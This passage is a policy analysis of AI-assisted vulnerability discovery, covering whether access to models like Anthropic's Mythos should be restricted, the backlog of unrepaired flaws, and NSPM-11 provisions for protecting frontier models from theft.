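A defender has to close every important gap because an intruder needs only one. Restricting a model to 50 organisations leaves thousands of hospitals, water companies and town councils to search for flaws with weaker tools. CISA, which would normally advise them, had lost more than a third of its staff by April. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's early programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The consulting firm Booz Allen says one analyst used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months.

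Restricting access also works only temporarily. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI could change cyber threats within months. In the British test, the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, no government or developer will be able to decide who uses it. Defenders who have repaired their systems by then will be much safer than those who were waiting for permission to use the restricted models.

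The strongest reason for caution is that finding flaws is faster than repairing them. Anthropic has not said how serious the 129,000 flaws were or how many their owners have fixed, and it expects checking and repair to become the bottleneck. In the example with 1,000 flaws, an agency that can repair 100 a month needs eight months to repair what one model finds. A second model adds 90 flaws to a list that is already too long, and attackers would have reason to steal that list. Such an agency should probably hire engineers before it pays for another model. Broad access therefore makes most sense for organisations that can act on the results, and for tools that draft a repair for each flaw they report.

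### Protecting the models from theft

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, including from distillation. The White House says the government may offer intelligence about threats, joint exercises that test the companies' systems by attacking them, help with vetting staff, shared security research and better protection for data centres. Section 5(e) calls for baseline security practices across the national security agencies themselves.

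In the earlier example, such help could reduce the risk of theft far more than buying from fewer suppliers would. If it halved each company's yearly chance of a theft from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one among eight would fall from 15% to 8%. Buying from one company instead of eight would lower the chance by only about one percentage point. The halving is a guess, and state-backed thieves may be very hard to stop, but the comparison favours protecting every developer over buying from fewer.

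The partnerships are voluntary, and the memorandum does not require vendors to join one before selling to the government. A buyer could set that condition itself, for example by requiring each vendor to withstand the same attempted break-in before its model reaches a secret network. The memorandum also does not limit the partnerships to current suppliers. That matters for Anthropic, because someone who stole Mythos could use it against the Pentagon's networks whether or not the Pentagon was a customer.
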